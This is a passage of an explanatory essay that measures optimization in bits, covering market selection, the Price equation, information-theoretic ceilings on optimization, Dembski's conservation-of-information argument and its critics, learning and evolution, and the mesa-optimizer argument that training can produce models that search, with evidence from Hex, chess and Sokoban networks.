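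If the truth is instead 71%, the first trader settles on 70% and loses a little every day, while the second keeps improving. Easley and colleagues prove that the first trader eventually vanishes, however small the error. But with daily bets, an error of one percentage point would take roughly 40 years to cancel the first trader's early lead.

Traders may not live long enough for the market to reward more accurate beliefs. In the model in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new traders replace old ones who die. Prices mostly reflect the beliefs of people who grew rich by being right in the past, and traders with more accurate beliefs die before they can profit much from those beliefs.

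### Whether firms evolve

Selection can reweight bets exactly because a bet stays the same as money moves. Firms are less stable, and Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that they copy themselves too poorly to evolve complex features. A spinoff may inherit some of its parent's culture, but much of a company's character comes from leaders who can't be copied. DNA is copied so accurately that a useful gene can last long enough for later genes to build on it. If firms stop resembling their ancestors after four generations, selection can accumulate improvements over only four generations.

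Selection affects what we see even without inheritance. Stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be visible at any given time, but new stars don't inherit long lives from the survivors. Bankruptcy similarly removes some bad firms without creating better ones. About a third of new American businesses last ten years, so surviving that long amounts to only about 1.6 bits of selection. A company's software, contracts and factory layouts can take many thousands of bits to specify, and most of that information comes from the people who planned them.

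One commenter replies that firms can copy a rival's successful idea without having offspring. Another doubts that they do so reliably, citing statistical quality control, which its advocates spent decades trying to spread among American manufacturers. Franchises are a stronger counterexample because thousands of restaurants can follow the same manual. But headquarters writes that manual, usually deliberately, and a chain that allows no local changes has little variation for selection to act on. Yudkowsky's argument holds for complex designs, but a single round of selection can still matter a great deal when one existing type of firm is much better than the rest.

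### Selection and improvement in productivity

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, gives a way to measure how much selection contributes. It splits the change in an average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a firm's productivity and w is its growth relative to the average firm. The first term, the covariance, is positive if more productive firms grow faster. The second is the average improvement inside firms, weighted by growth. Yudkowsky uses the first term alone, which is enough when offspring match their parents.

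Suppose two bakeries employ equal numbers of people. One makes 10 loaves per hour of work and the other makes 20, for an average of 15. A year later, the more productive bakery has 60% of the workers and makes 22 loaves per hour of work, while the other makes 11. The average is now 17.6. The shift of workers to the more productive bakery accounts for 1 loaf of the increase, and improvement inside the bakeries accounts for the other 1.6.

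The division depends partly on convention. Weighting the improvements by the original workforce gives 1.5 loaves and leaves 0.1 from the better bakery both growing and improving. That leftover can be large in real data. In Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan's study of American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987, improvement within continuing plants explained about half of productivity growth by one method and about two-thirds by another.

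Industries also differ. The same economists found that in American retail in the 1990s, nearly all productivity growth came from new stores replacing less productive ones. Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated in 2019 that most growth in private business as a whole from 1983 to 2013 came from existing firms. Firms appeared to contribute more to growth by improving their own products than by displacing competitors' products.

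Selection among American firms also seems to have weakened. In 2020 Ryan Decker and colleagues reported that productivity differences between firms had grown over recent decades, but that hiring had become less responsive to them. In the Price equation, a weaker response lowers the covariance.

These estimates divide growth into reallocation and improvement, but they don't separate blind selection from planning, because either part can involve foresight. A bakery may grow because its owner foresaw demand and borrowed money to expand, which counts as reallocation. It may also become more productive by trying ten recipes and keeping the one that sells, which counts as improvement.

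### When more selection lowers skill

Even strong selection can favor the wrong firms. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates 50 firms, each with high (1) or low (0) skill. A firm's performance is its skill plus luck. In every period, the worst-performing 10% close and new firms replace them. On average, half of the new firms have high skill.

If each firm draws its luck once and keeps it, the result depends on how common extreme luck is. In a population that starts half skilled, the share of skilled firms keeps rising when luck follows a bell curve. When luck has a long tail, meaning that enormous strokes of luck are less rare, the share rises at first and then falls back toward half. The table shows why, using the paper's two distributions of luck.

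| Performance needed to survive | Skilled survivors, bell-curve luck | Skilled survivors, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 53% |

A skilled firm needs luck of 9 to reach a performance of 10, and an unskilled firm needs luck of 10. If the distribution of luck has a long tail, luck of 10 is almost as likely as luck of 9, so survival is weak evidence of skill. Raising the performance needed to survive from 1 to 10 increases the selection from 1.4 to 4.9 bits but makes the survivors less skilled on average.

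The effect disappears if firms draw new luck every period, because an unskilled firm then has to keep getting lucky. It can return if luck accumulates and enough firms close each period. It is unclear how often real markets meet these conditions, but some luck could plausibly last, such as a city building a train station next to an ordinary café. Average performance keeps rising throughout, so investors may not mind. But someone who wants to learn how to run a café might do better to study firms that have survived for a moderate time than the oldest ones.

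### Profit, surplus and survival

Markets usually deserve less credit than natural selection for what their agents achieve. Competition may teach a founder some lessons and decide whether her company lasts, but she already had her brain, her education and often her business plan when she entered the market. Selection also doesn't explain all the gains from trade, since Gode and Sunder's traders achieved almost all of them without any selection among traders.

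The harder problem is choosing an objective. Suppose a locksmith can cut a key for $1, and four customers value one at $10, $8, $6 and $4. At a price of $4, all four buy, the locksmith's profit is $12, and the surplus, or total gain from trade, is $24. At $6, only three buy, so profit rises to $15 but surplus falls to $21. The higher price is therefore better only if the objective is profit rather than surplus. If several locksmiths compete, the price should fall, which raises surplus and lowers profit.

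Survival ranks outcomes differently again. A locksmith with large savings can outlast a more efficient rival who has none, just as Omar outlasts Ruth when she spends too much. Survival is also a very coarse objective. If it means lasting ten years, every firm that does scores the same 1.6 bits, whether it barely broke even or transformed its industry.

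## Whether an agent can be a stronger optimizer than the process that made it

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago. At one bit of selection per generation, natural selection has supplied about 280,000 bits since then. A novelist seems able to exceed that in a year. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, while random typing on 27 keys (26 letters and a space) produces 4.75. Each character of readable English is worth the difference, about 3.75 bits, so a novel of 500,000 characters scores about 1.9 million bits on Yudkowsky's measure. That is nearly seven times what selection supplied since the split. Sexual reproduction may have let selection supply far more than one bit per generation, but a novelist could still exceed the larger total by writing more novels.

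If selection put a limited number of bits into an agent, it is hard to see how the agent's acts could be more improbable than that number of bits implies. One response is that they can't be, and that any apparent extra bits are a counting error.

### The argument for a ceiling

Suppose an oven dial has 16 positions, grouped into eight pairs, and each pair bakes a different kind of loaf. If a baker always picks position 5, the KL divergence from a uniformly random setting is four bits when measured over dial positions, but only three bits when measured over kinds of loaf.

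This is an example of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory that Wentworth applied to optimization. Suppose an optimizer affects one thing directly, that thing affects another, and so on down a chain. If every later step works the same way with or without the optimizer, the divergence from the baseline can shrink along the chain but never grow.

The proof takes a few lines. Call the first link A and the second B. The divergence of the pair splits in two ways:

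D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B given A)

D(A and B) = D(B) + D(A given B)

B responds to A in the same way in both cases, so D(B given A) is zero. D(A given B) can't be negative. So D(B) is at most D(A).

Natural selection shapes the genome, the genome helps build the brain, and the brain produces the book. If selection has moved human genomes 280,000 bits from where chance would have left them, it can't have moved human books any further. Hledík and colleagues' finding that traits can't hold more information than genomes relies on the same principle.

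How much the ceiling rules out depends on the baseline. Suppose an operator controls a drawbridge with 20 switches. If the baseline is random settings, the operator can supply at most 20 bits, and so can't cause anything that random settings would cause less than once in 2²⁰ tries. But if the switches would all stay off without the operator, any other setting has a baseline probability of zero, so the divergence can be infinite and the ceiling rules nothing out.

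### Active information and its critics

A second argument for a ceiling comes from the literature on intelligent design (ID), the claim that living things show signs of a deliberate designer. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this claim. The mathematician William Dembski, a leading ID advocate, worked with the engineer Robert Marks on theorems about search. *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (Dembski, 2009) presented one of their papers as support for ID.

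*Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) defines three quantities. Let p be the chance that blind search hits a target, and q the chance that an assisted search does.

- Endogenous information, −log₂ p, is the difficulty of the original problem.
- Exogenous information, −log₂ q, is the difficulty that remains with assistance.
- Active information, log₂(q/p), is the difference between them.

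Suppose a thief gets eight tries at a lock with five wheels of ten digits. The chance of opening it is 8 in 100,000, so the problem has 13.6 bits of endogenous information. If the thief learns that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The five-bit reduction is the active information the tip provides.

These definitions are harmless and close to measures that biologists and AI researchers already use. The dispute is over where active information comes from. Dembski and Marks argue that a search algorithm can't create it, and that in computer searches it comes from the programmer.

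*The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) offers two theorems in support. The first is a version of the no-free-lunch result. If a search favors some targets over others, its average active information over all targets is negative. Dembski and Marks take this to mean that such a search does worse than blind search on average, but the result depends on averaging logarithms. For example, a ring is equally likely to be in any of four drawers, and someone opens the first drawer half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. The average active information is −0.19 bits, yet the chance of finding the ring on one try is one in four, the same as for blind search.

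The second theorem concerns the difficulty of finding a good search. Suppose the ring is in one of 1,000 drawers, and every way of dividing probability among the drawers counts as a possible search. A search that gives the right drawer a 10% chance is 100 times better than blind guessing, which is 6.6 bits of active information. If someone chooses a search at random, the chance of getting one at least that good is 0.9⁹⁹⁹, so finding such a search is a 152-bit problem, far harder than finding the ring by blind guessing.

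Dembski concludes that a successful search only passes on information it received from elsewhere. He calls this principle the law of conservation of information and still defends it in ID the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026). If the principle held for agents, everything an engineer achieved would have to come from whatever produced the engineer.

The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English examined a later version of the argument, by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert. Felsenstein confirms in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) that they don't dispute the mathematics, but they object to how the argument defines a search. In *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015), they point out that the pool of possible searches includes processes that ignore fitness and processes that seek out the worst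 genomes. Any process that tends to move toward higher fitness is already in a tiny, unusually successful minority.

Their example is a simple creature with 1,000 letters of DNA. Each generation, it checks all 3,000 genomes that differ from its own by one letter and switches to the fittest if that one is fitter than its own. The target is the single fittest genome. Within one step, the creature can reach the target from 3,001 starting genomes instead of one, which is about 11.6 bits of active information. Within 49 steps on a perfectly smooth fitness surface, it can reach the target from about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting genomes, or 356 bits. If each correct letter raises fitness separately, 1,000 steps are enough from any starting genome, and the creature gains all 2,000 bits.

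Evolution can improve fitness even on an extremely rough fitness surface. English simulated one on which changing a single letter of the genome gave a completely random new fitness. The creature soon got stuck, but typically on a genome fitter than 99.98% of all genomes, or about 12 bits by rank. Real fitness surfaces are much smoother. Felsenstein and English attribute this to ordinary physics, in which distant things interact weakly, so most mutations don't scramble the effects of all the other genes.

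Ewert has accepted part of this. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes him conceding that weak long-range interactions would make the surface somewhat smoother, and that it would then supply some active information. A defender of design can still ask who chose the laws of physics. Felsenstein and English reply that this is a question for cosmologists, since biologists study what evolution does under the laws we have.

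Even if we accept the accounting, it doesn't limit how strongly an agent can optimize. According to *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), Dembski and Marks's picture implies that natural selection transfers information from the fitness surface into the genome rather than creating it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who tests bridge designs transfers information from steel and gravity into the bridge. That information never passed through natural selection, so the amount selection put into the engineer doesn't limit how much the engineer can put into the bridge.

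### Five bits of selection, a thousand bits of result

The data-processing inequality is a sounder basis for a ceiling, but it doesn't limit how improbable an agent's results would be without the agent. Suppose a factory can wire a robot in 32 ways, only one of which makes it check every coin on a floor and turn over the tails. An inspector who picks that wiring supplies five bits of selection. The robot is then given 1,000 randomly scattered coins and leaves them all heads up. Without the robot, the chance of that was one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the result counts as 1,000 bits of optimization.

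The ceiling still holds because it applies to the inspector's effect relative to a random choice of wiring. A random choice would produce the same floor of heads about one time in 32, so the inspector's effect on the coins is only five bits. The robot's effect is 1,000 bits because it is measured relative to a floor with no robot.

The same change of baseline explains how a novelist's bit count can exceed that of the selection that produced humans. The 280,000 bits are measured against the genomes that chance would have produced, while the 1.9 million are measured against random typing. Without selection, there would still have been a chance of roughly one in 2²⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of getting similar genomes, and with them people who write books. That chance is far higher than the chance of getting a novel by random typing.

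A short description can therefore produce a very improbable result, as when a few lines of code print ten million identical bits. Comments on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* discuss whether this applies to genomes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a programmer who can correct only K bits of a program, while the rest arise at random or follow from earlier ones. Far more than K bits of the finished program may still be useful.

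Yudkowsky replied that DNA is less flexible because selection has to protect every letter that matters from copying errors, even if the sequence could be compressed. But he agreed that this applies to the genome and not to the adult brain, which becomes more complex once it is exposed to the world. The programmer's K bits and the genome's letters are specifications, and the finished system can contain much that they leave out.

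### What observation adds

The coin robot also needs to see the coins, because turning them over without looking would leave them as random as before. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd prove a limit on how much looking can help, which they first published in 2000.

They measure success by the fall in entropy, or how unpredictable a system is. A controller that acts without looking is open-loop, and one that reacts to what it observes is closed-loop. Let X be the system's starting state and C the action the controller takes. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits that the action reveals about the starting state. Their theorem is

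ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_closed is the fall in entropy with observation and ΔH_open is the largest fall that any fixed action could achieve, from any starting distribution. Each bit of observation can remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

The proof starts with the occasions on which the controller took one particular action. On those occasions it behaved like an open-loop controller, so it can't have removed more than ΔH_open. Averaged over all actions, the remaining entropy is therefore at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open, where H(X|C) is the uncertainty about the starting state once the action is known. Not knowing the action can't lower the remaining entropy, so the total fall is at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open, and H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

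For the robot, ΔH_open is zero, because turning over a random coin leaves it random. A perfect look at each coin gives the robot one bit of information, and the robot removes one bit of entropy. If its camera misreads 11% of the coins, each look gives half a bit. The robot then leaves 89% of the coins heads up, which removes half a bit of entropy per coin. The bound is therefore exact in both cases.

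The bound is less useful when the robot can remove a lot of entropy without looking. If it could melt all the coins into one lump, the result would be completely predictable even with its camera off. ΔH_open would then be large, and a floor of heads would no longer prove that the robot had looked. Entropy also doesn't measure whether a goal was met, so a robot that left every coin tails up would remove just as much entropy as one that left every coin heads up.

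For agents that evolution produced, the theorem identifies a source of bits outside the genome. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about ten million bits a second to the brain. At that rate, one eye takes about ten minutes to send as many bits as the human genome can hold. Most of those bits are irrelevant to what the person is doing. The ability to use the rest is largely inherited, but the particular bits that lead a driver to brake for a dog are not in the genome.

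Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization an agent can gain from one bit of observation. He measured optimization differently, by how well an agent can steer the outcome toward whichever goal it receives. He conjectured that one bit of observation could add at most one bit of this kind of control, but then found a counterexample. In it, a machine publishes any million-bit message if the sender enters the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds about once in 2⁵⁰ tries, and so transmits only about a billionth of a bit on average, while one who has seen it can transmit all million bits. The password therefore adds about 20,000 bits of control for each bit of observation, and a longer message would raise that figure without limit.

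This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd. Without the password, the machine publishes almost nothing, so its output is already predictable and has hardly any entropy to remove. The password lets the sender choose from more outcomes.

An agent's observations can have effects much larger than their size in bits. A password has such effects only because somebody built the machine that accepts it, as with the village idiot who knows the code to a huge bank account. But facts about nature can work in a similar way without anyone having arranged them. In the early twentieth century, a team at the German chemical company BASF tested roughly 2,500 substances to find a good catalyst for making ammonia. Naming one substance out of 2,500 takes about 11 bits, and the fertilizer that the catalyst made possible now helps to feed billions of people. The chemists also needed a great deal of other knowledge,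 so the 11 bits account for only part of this effect.

### Learning within a lifetime

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, a 1987 paper by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, uses a simple simulation to show selection and learning producing a result together. Each organism has a brain with 20 connections, each of which can be on or off. Only one combination is useful, and a nearly correct one is worth nothing. A random guess has a 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) chance of being right.

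Each connection has a gene that turns it on, turns it off or leaves it undecided. In the first generation, half the genes are undecided, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. Each of the 1,000 organisms gets 1,000 learning trials. In each trial, it sets its undecided connections at random, and it stops if it finds the right combination. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it tends to have. An organism with every connection right from the start has about 20 times as many offspring as one that never succeeds.

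An organism with one wrong gene cannot learn the combination. An organism has no wrong genes with probability 0.75²⁰, so only about three in the first generation can learn it. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 organisms learns it is about 43%. A million random guesses would succeed 61% of the time, so learning is no better than blind search at finding the first solution.

Learning lets selection favor organisms that have only some of the right genes. Without it, an organism with 11 right genes is no fitter than one with ten. When organisms can learn, one with ten right genes and ten undecided ones succeeds about 62% of the time. Fixing one more gene correctly halves the number of combinations left to try and increases the organism's expected offspring by nearly 50%. Good genes therefore spread before any organism has all 20 of them. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the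 psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed something similar in 1896.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, wrong genes soon almost disappeared, but many undecided ones remained. An organism with only two undecided connections finds the answer in about four trials. Being born with both set correctly would raise its expected offspring by only about 0.3%, so selection against the last undecided genes is weak.

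An organism with 18 correct genes and two undecided ones succeeds almost every time. Relative to one blind guess, its success amounts to 20 bits of optimization. The table shows how well inheritance and learning each do alone.

| Means available | Chance of success | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|
| One random guess at all 20 connections | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Learning only: 1,000 guesses at all 20 | 1 in 1,049 | 10 |
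| Inheritance only: 18 right genes, one guess at the rest | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| Both | Almost certain | 0 |

Inheritance supplies 18 bits and learning supplies two if we count inheritance first, but each supplies ten if we count learning first. The order of events doesn't determine which we should count first. This organism inherited its genes before it learned anything, but selection found those genes only because earlier organisms could learn.

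Learning has some help even in the learning-only row, because Hinton and Nowlan built the simulated organisms to recognize the right combination as soon as they hit it. In a real animal, selection would have had to produce that ability, perhaps as a taste for sugar or a dislike of pain.

### Rules for assigning credit

The choice of rule matters more for a chess program, because its programmers do their work once but it can keep playing indefinitely. Suppose a program finds the best of 32 moves each turn, which counts as five bits, and plays 40 moves a game, for a total of 200 bits. If its code is a million bits long, choosing that code took at most a million bits, measured against random code of the same length. The program's total passes that figure after 5,000 games.

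The easiest rule to state gives the producer all the credit. The programmers then receive all two million bits, on the grounds that the program does only what its code specifies. This rule ignores the opponents, whose moves determined which positions the program had to solve. It also has no clear stopping point, since we could credit the same two million bits to the programmers' teachers and to natural selection, and adding up these scores would count the same good move several times.

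Crediting all the optimization to the product avoids that regress but counts inherited work again for every copy. If 1,000 identical organisms each have 18 right genes, and each gets the full 20 bits for succeeding, their total of 20,000 bits counts the same 18 inherited bits 1,000 times. Likewise, installing a chess program on a second computer would double the bits without anyone doing more programming.

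A third rule is to remove one contributor at a time and measure how much worse the result gets. For the organism with 18 right genes, removing the genes and leaving all 20 connections undecided makes the result ten bits worse, while removing learning makes it two bits worse. These losses add up to only 12 of the 20 bits because inheritance and learning can partly replace each other.

When two contributors can't replace each other, measuring each one's contribution by removing it overstates the total. Suppose a squirrel needs both strong teeth, which it inherits, and a technique for opening nuts, which it learns. It always gets the nut if it has both, but succeeds only once in 1,024 tries if it lacks either or both. Removing the teeth loses ten bits, and so does removing the technique, so the rule gives 20 bits of credit for a ten-bit result.

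One remedy is to average over the possible orders, a method Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The table compares the rules for Hinton and Nowlan's organism.

| Rule | Inheritance | Learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the producer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All to the product | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Removal, one at a time | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Average over both orders | 14 | 6 | 20 |

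Averaging always gives the right total, but like removal, its results depend on what replaces the missing contributor. If the 18 right genes are replaced with random on-or-off genes instead of undecided ones, the organism can no longer correct mistakes by learning. Removing inheritance then loses 18 bits instead of ten. Removing natural selection altogether would leave no organism to learn, and so nothing to measure.

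It is easier to tell whether an agent is a stronger optimizer than the process that made it when the two can attempt the same task separately. None of the engineers who built Deep Blue could have beaten Kasparov, so the program was the stronger optimizer at chess, however much of its strength came from them. We can measure what the program added by comparing results with and without it, keeping the engineers in both cases. If we remove the engineers too, we measure what they and the program achieved together. That figure already includes the program's games, so adding it to the program's own score would count them twice.

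## The argument that training produces models that search

Deep Blue searched through possible moves because its programmers built it to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that training can also produce a model that searches, even if nobody intends it. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and such a model a mesa-optimizer.

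"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures in bits how much optimization training and the trained model each do. It hypothesizes that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these in advance by tuning the model's responses, or the model can supply them as it runs by searching for a good action. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so search would add nothing. Chess has far too many positions for training to tune a separate response to each one.

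### Two sources of bits

Suppose a delivery robot works in N towns that have nothing in common, so what it learns about one is useless in the others. Training supplies P bits in all. It takes f(x) of them to produce a robot that can add x bits of its own by searching for a route. The rest go into tuning the robot's habits, and the towns have to share them. The robot can use all x bits of search in whichever town it is in. Each town therefore gets a total of

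(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at the x that makes this total as large as possible, provided f(x) is no more than P.

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = x² (invented values), one more bit of search uses about 2x bits of training, which leaves about 2x/N fewer bits of tuning per town. More search is worthwhile until that reduction reaches one bit, so the best x is N/2. For 100 towns that would be 50, but 50 bits of search would require 2,500 bits of training. The 1,000 bits available can produce at most √1,000, or about 31.6, bits of search, and that leaves nothing for tuning.

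| Towns | Bits of search | Bits of tuning per town | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 1 |

With ten towns, search adds only 2.5 bits to the total. Above about 63 towns, the robot's whole total comes from search, and adding more towns no longer lowers it.

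Hubinger and colleagues conclude that varied environments make training more likely to produce mesa-optimizers. In their illustration, natural selection has to divide its bits of optimization among all the situations a plant might face, so the plant's responses stay simple, while an animal with a nervous system can work out a response when a situation arises. They call the formula a toy model with many questionable assumptions and say their comparison with evolution would not survive intense scrutiny.

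### Testing the assumptions

The bits from tuning and search can be added only if search further narrows the options that tuning leaves. Suppose a chess position has 32 legal moves. Tuning alone would narrow them to the best four, which is three bits, and search alone would narrow them to the best two, which is four bits. The sum is seven bits, but picking the single best move is only five. The sum can also be too low, because a program tuned to pick out promising moves can search further ahead in the same time.

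Hubinger and colleagues also assume that P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps, but some steps supply far more information than others. A pass-or-fail reward, for example, supplies almost none while the model nearly always fails. A wrong value for P changes the point at which search takes over, but training still favors search. With a million bits of training instead of 1,000, search would take over completely at 2,000 towns instead of 63.

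The assumption that f doesn't depend on N matters more. Hubinger and colleagues defend it by arguing that a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it runs, though they admit that f won't be completely independent of the environment. A route planner works the same way everywhere, but it needs a map of each town. Suppose storing the maps makes f grow with the number of towns, so that f(x) = Nx²/10. The best x is then 5 for both 10 and 100 towns, so variety no longer favors more search. The original assumption is safer if the robot can map a town by looking around.

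Real tasks also have more in common than these towns do. If 100 towns share ten street plans, N is effectively ten, and the robot can rely mostly on habit. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. Chess games, for example, differ in detail, but "don't leave your queen undefended" is good advice in most of them.

Finally, training may not find the best x. Suppose a complete route planner takes 500 bits to build and supplies 20 bits in every town, but an incomplete one supplies nothing. With 100 towns, the planner raises the total for each town from 10 bits to 25. Gradient descent may still never build it, because the first 499 bits would reduce tuning and bring no benefit. This problem doesn't show up when f(x) = x², because the first small amounts of search then take almost no bits.

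Gradient descent can produce a mesa-optimizer only if a path of small changes leads to one and performance improves more or less steadily along the way. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. They expect such paths to be more likely in larger models, which can represent more kinds of algorithm.

### Short programs and fast programs

Search might arise even in a single environment, because training tends to favor simple models and a search can be a short way to specify complicated behavior. Memorizing the way through a maze with 1,000 two-way forks takes 1,000 bits, while a general program for finding paths might take 500. Training that strongly favored short descriptions could produce the general program even if it used only that one maze. If the maze had only 100 forks, memorizing the path would take fewer bits than the general program.

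Natural selection may favor compression more strongly than gradient descent does. It can specify a brain only through DNA, which holds far too little information to describe each of the brain's connections, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter of a network directly.

A penalty on running time has the opposite effect. Following a memorized path is quick, while a search takes time on every run, so the penalty should favor models whose training did more of the computation in advance. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

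A network's design can impose a time limit too. If a network has to answer after 15 layers of calculation, any search has to fit into those layers. A network that can store intermediate results and keep calculating can search for longer. Programmers can also build in a search themselves, as they did with Deep Blue, and a learned search then has less to add.

### How much search replaces how much training

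*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how far training and search can replace each other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards of different sizes. On the 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search per move, until the search was down to a single position.

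Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation, similar to the one for the toy model, is that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

Whether extra training or extra search uses less compute depends on how often people use the network. Suppose the initial training uses as much compute as a million moves with the original amount of search. Ten times as much training adds the compute of nine million such moves, while 15 times as much search adds the compute of 14 such moves to every move played. The extra training uses less compute in total after about 640,000 moves.

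Jones also found that a network with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two-thirds of their games. The odds are the same in a game where the highest random number wins and one player draws twice as many numbers as the other. In that game, doubling the number of draws adds one bit. If training in Hex works similarly, bits grow with the logarithm of training computation, not in proportion to it as the toy model assumes. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

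Language models have a similar exchange rate on at least one test. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The article, however, gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25.

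Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off beyond a certain number of reasoning tokens, and that models with more training scored higher at any given number. The benefit of extra reasoning also depended on the task. Of two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller on a test of scientific programming, but gained less on a test of customer-service tasks. These results don't fit a formula in which search adds the same number of bits regardless of how good the tuning is.

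Reinforcement learning appears to use computation less efficiently than reasoning does. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the slopes of charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. He estimated that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved results only as much as a threefold increase in reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is thin, because the charts contain few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis. It also cites a newer training method with more than twice the slope of an older one.

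The toy model's problem of how to divide a budget also arises in practice. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of model size, training data and number of attempts per problem. Halving a model's size allows twice as many attempts with the same compute. If the larger model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. The smaller model gets 20 attempts, so it needs a success rate of only 5.1% per attempt to match that.

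Roberts and colleagues found that developers who plan to have a model attempt each problem many times should train smaller models on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. In practice, a judge has to identify the right answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a simplified mathematical model of that step and concludes that using extra compute for more attempts is better than using it for more training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

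More training can also let a model solve harder problems without shortening its reasoning. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested one family of models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. Larger models could solve longer problems, with diminishing gains, but did not consistently use fewer tokens to reach a correct answer.

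The amount of search isn't necessarily fixed during training, either. According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), some models keep improving with far more computation per task than they used in training. In the toy model, every extra bit of search has to come out of the training budget. If a model can run for longer, it can gain some of those bits without using any of that budget.

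### Chess networks that play without a search program

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain network could probably play chess well only if it learned something like a tree search. Plain networks now play chess well. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes one that learned from the judgments of Stockfish, a leading chess program that uses search, and that picks its moves without a search program. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the network has 270 million parameters and a rating of 2895 in fast online games, which is grandmaster level.

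Search still has an advantage. The network did not fully match Stockfish, and its developers don't know whether a larger one would. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* lists ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, another program that uses search. Those ratings come from a different list than the network's 2895, so the difference between them doesn't show how much search improves play.

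Stockfish had also done a great deal of search on the positions the network learned from. The network's good play might therefore come from a huge collection of habits that summarize those earlier searches, or from a search inside the network. The only way to tell is to look at the network's internal calculations.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

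They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square, the probes could predict whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one.

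Probes can detect information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to represent the long route. When they changed the player's planned route in the network's last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. When they changed a box's planned route, it did so 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

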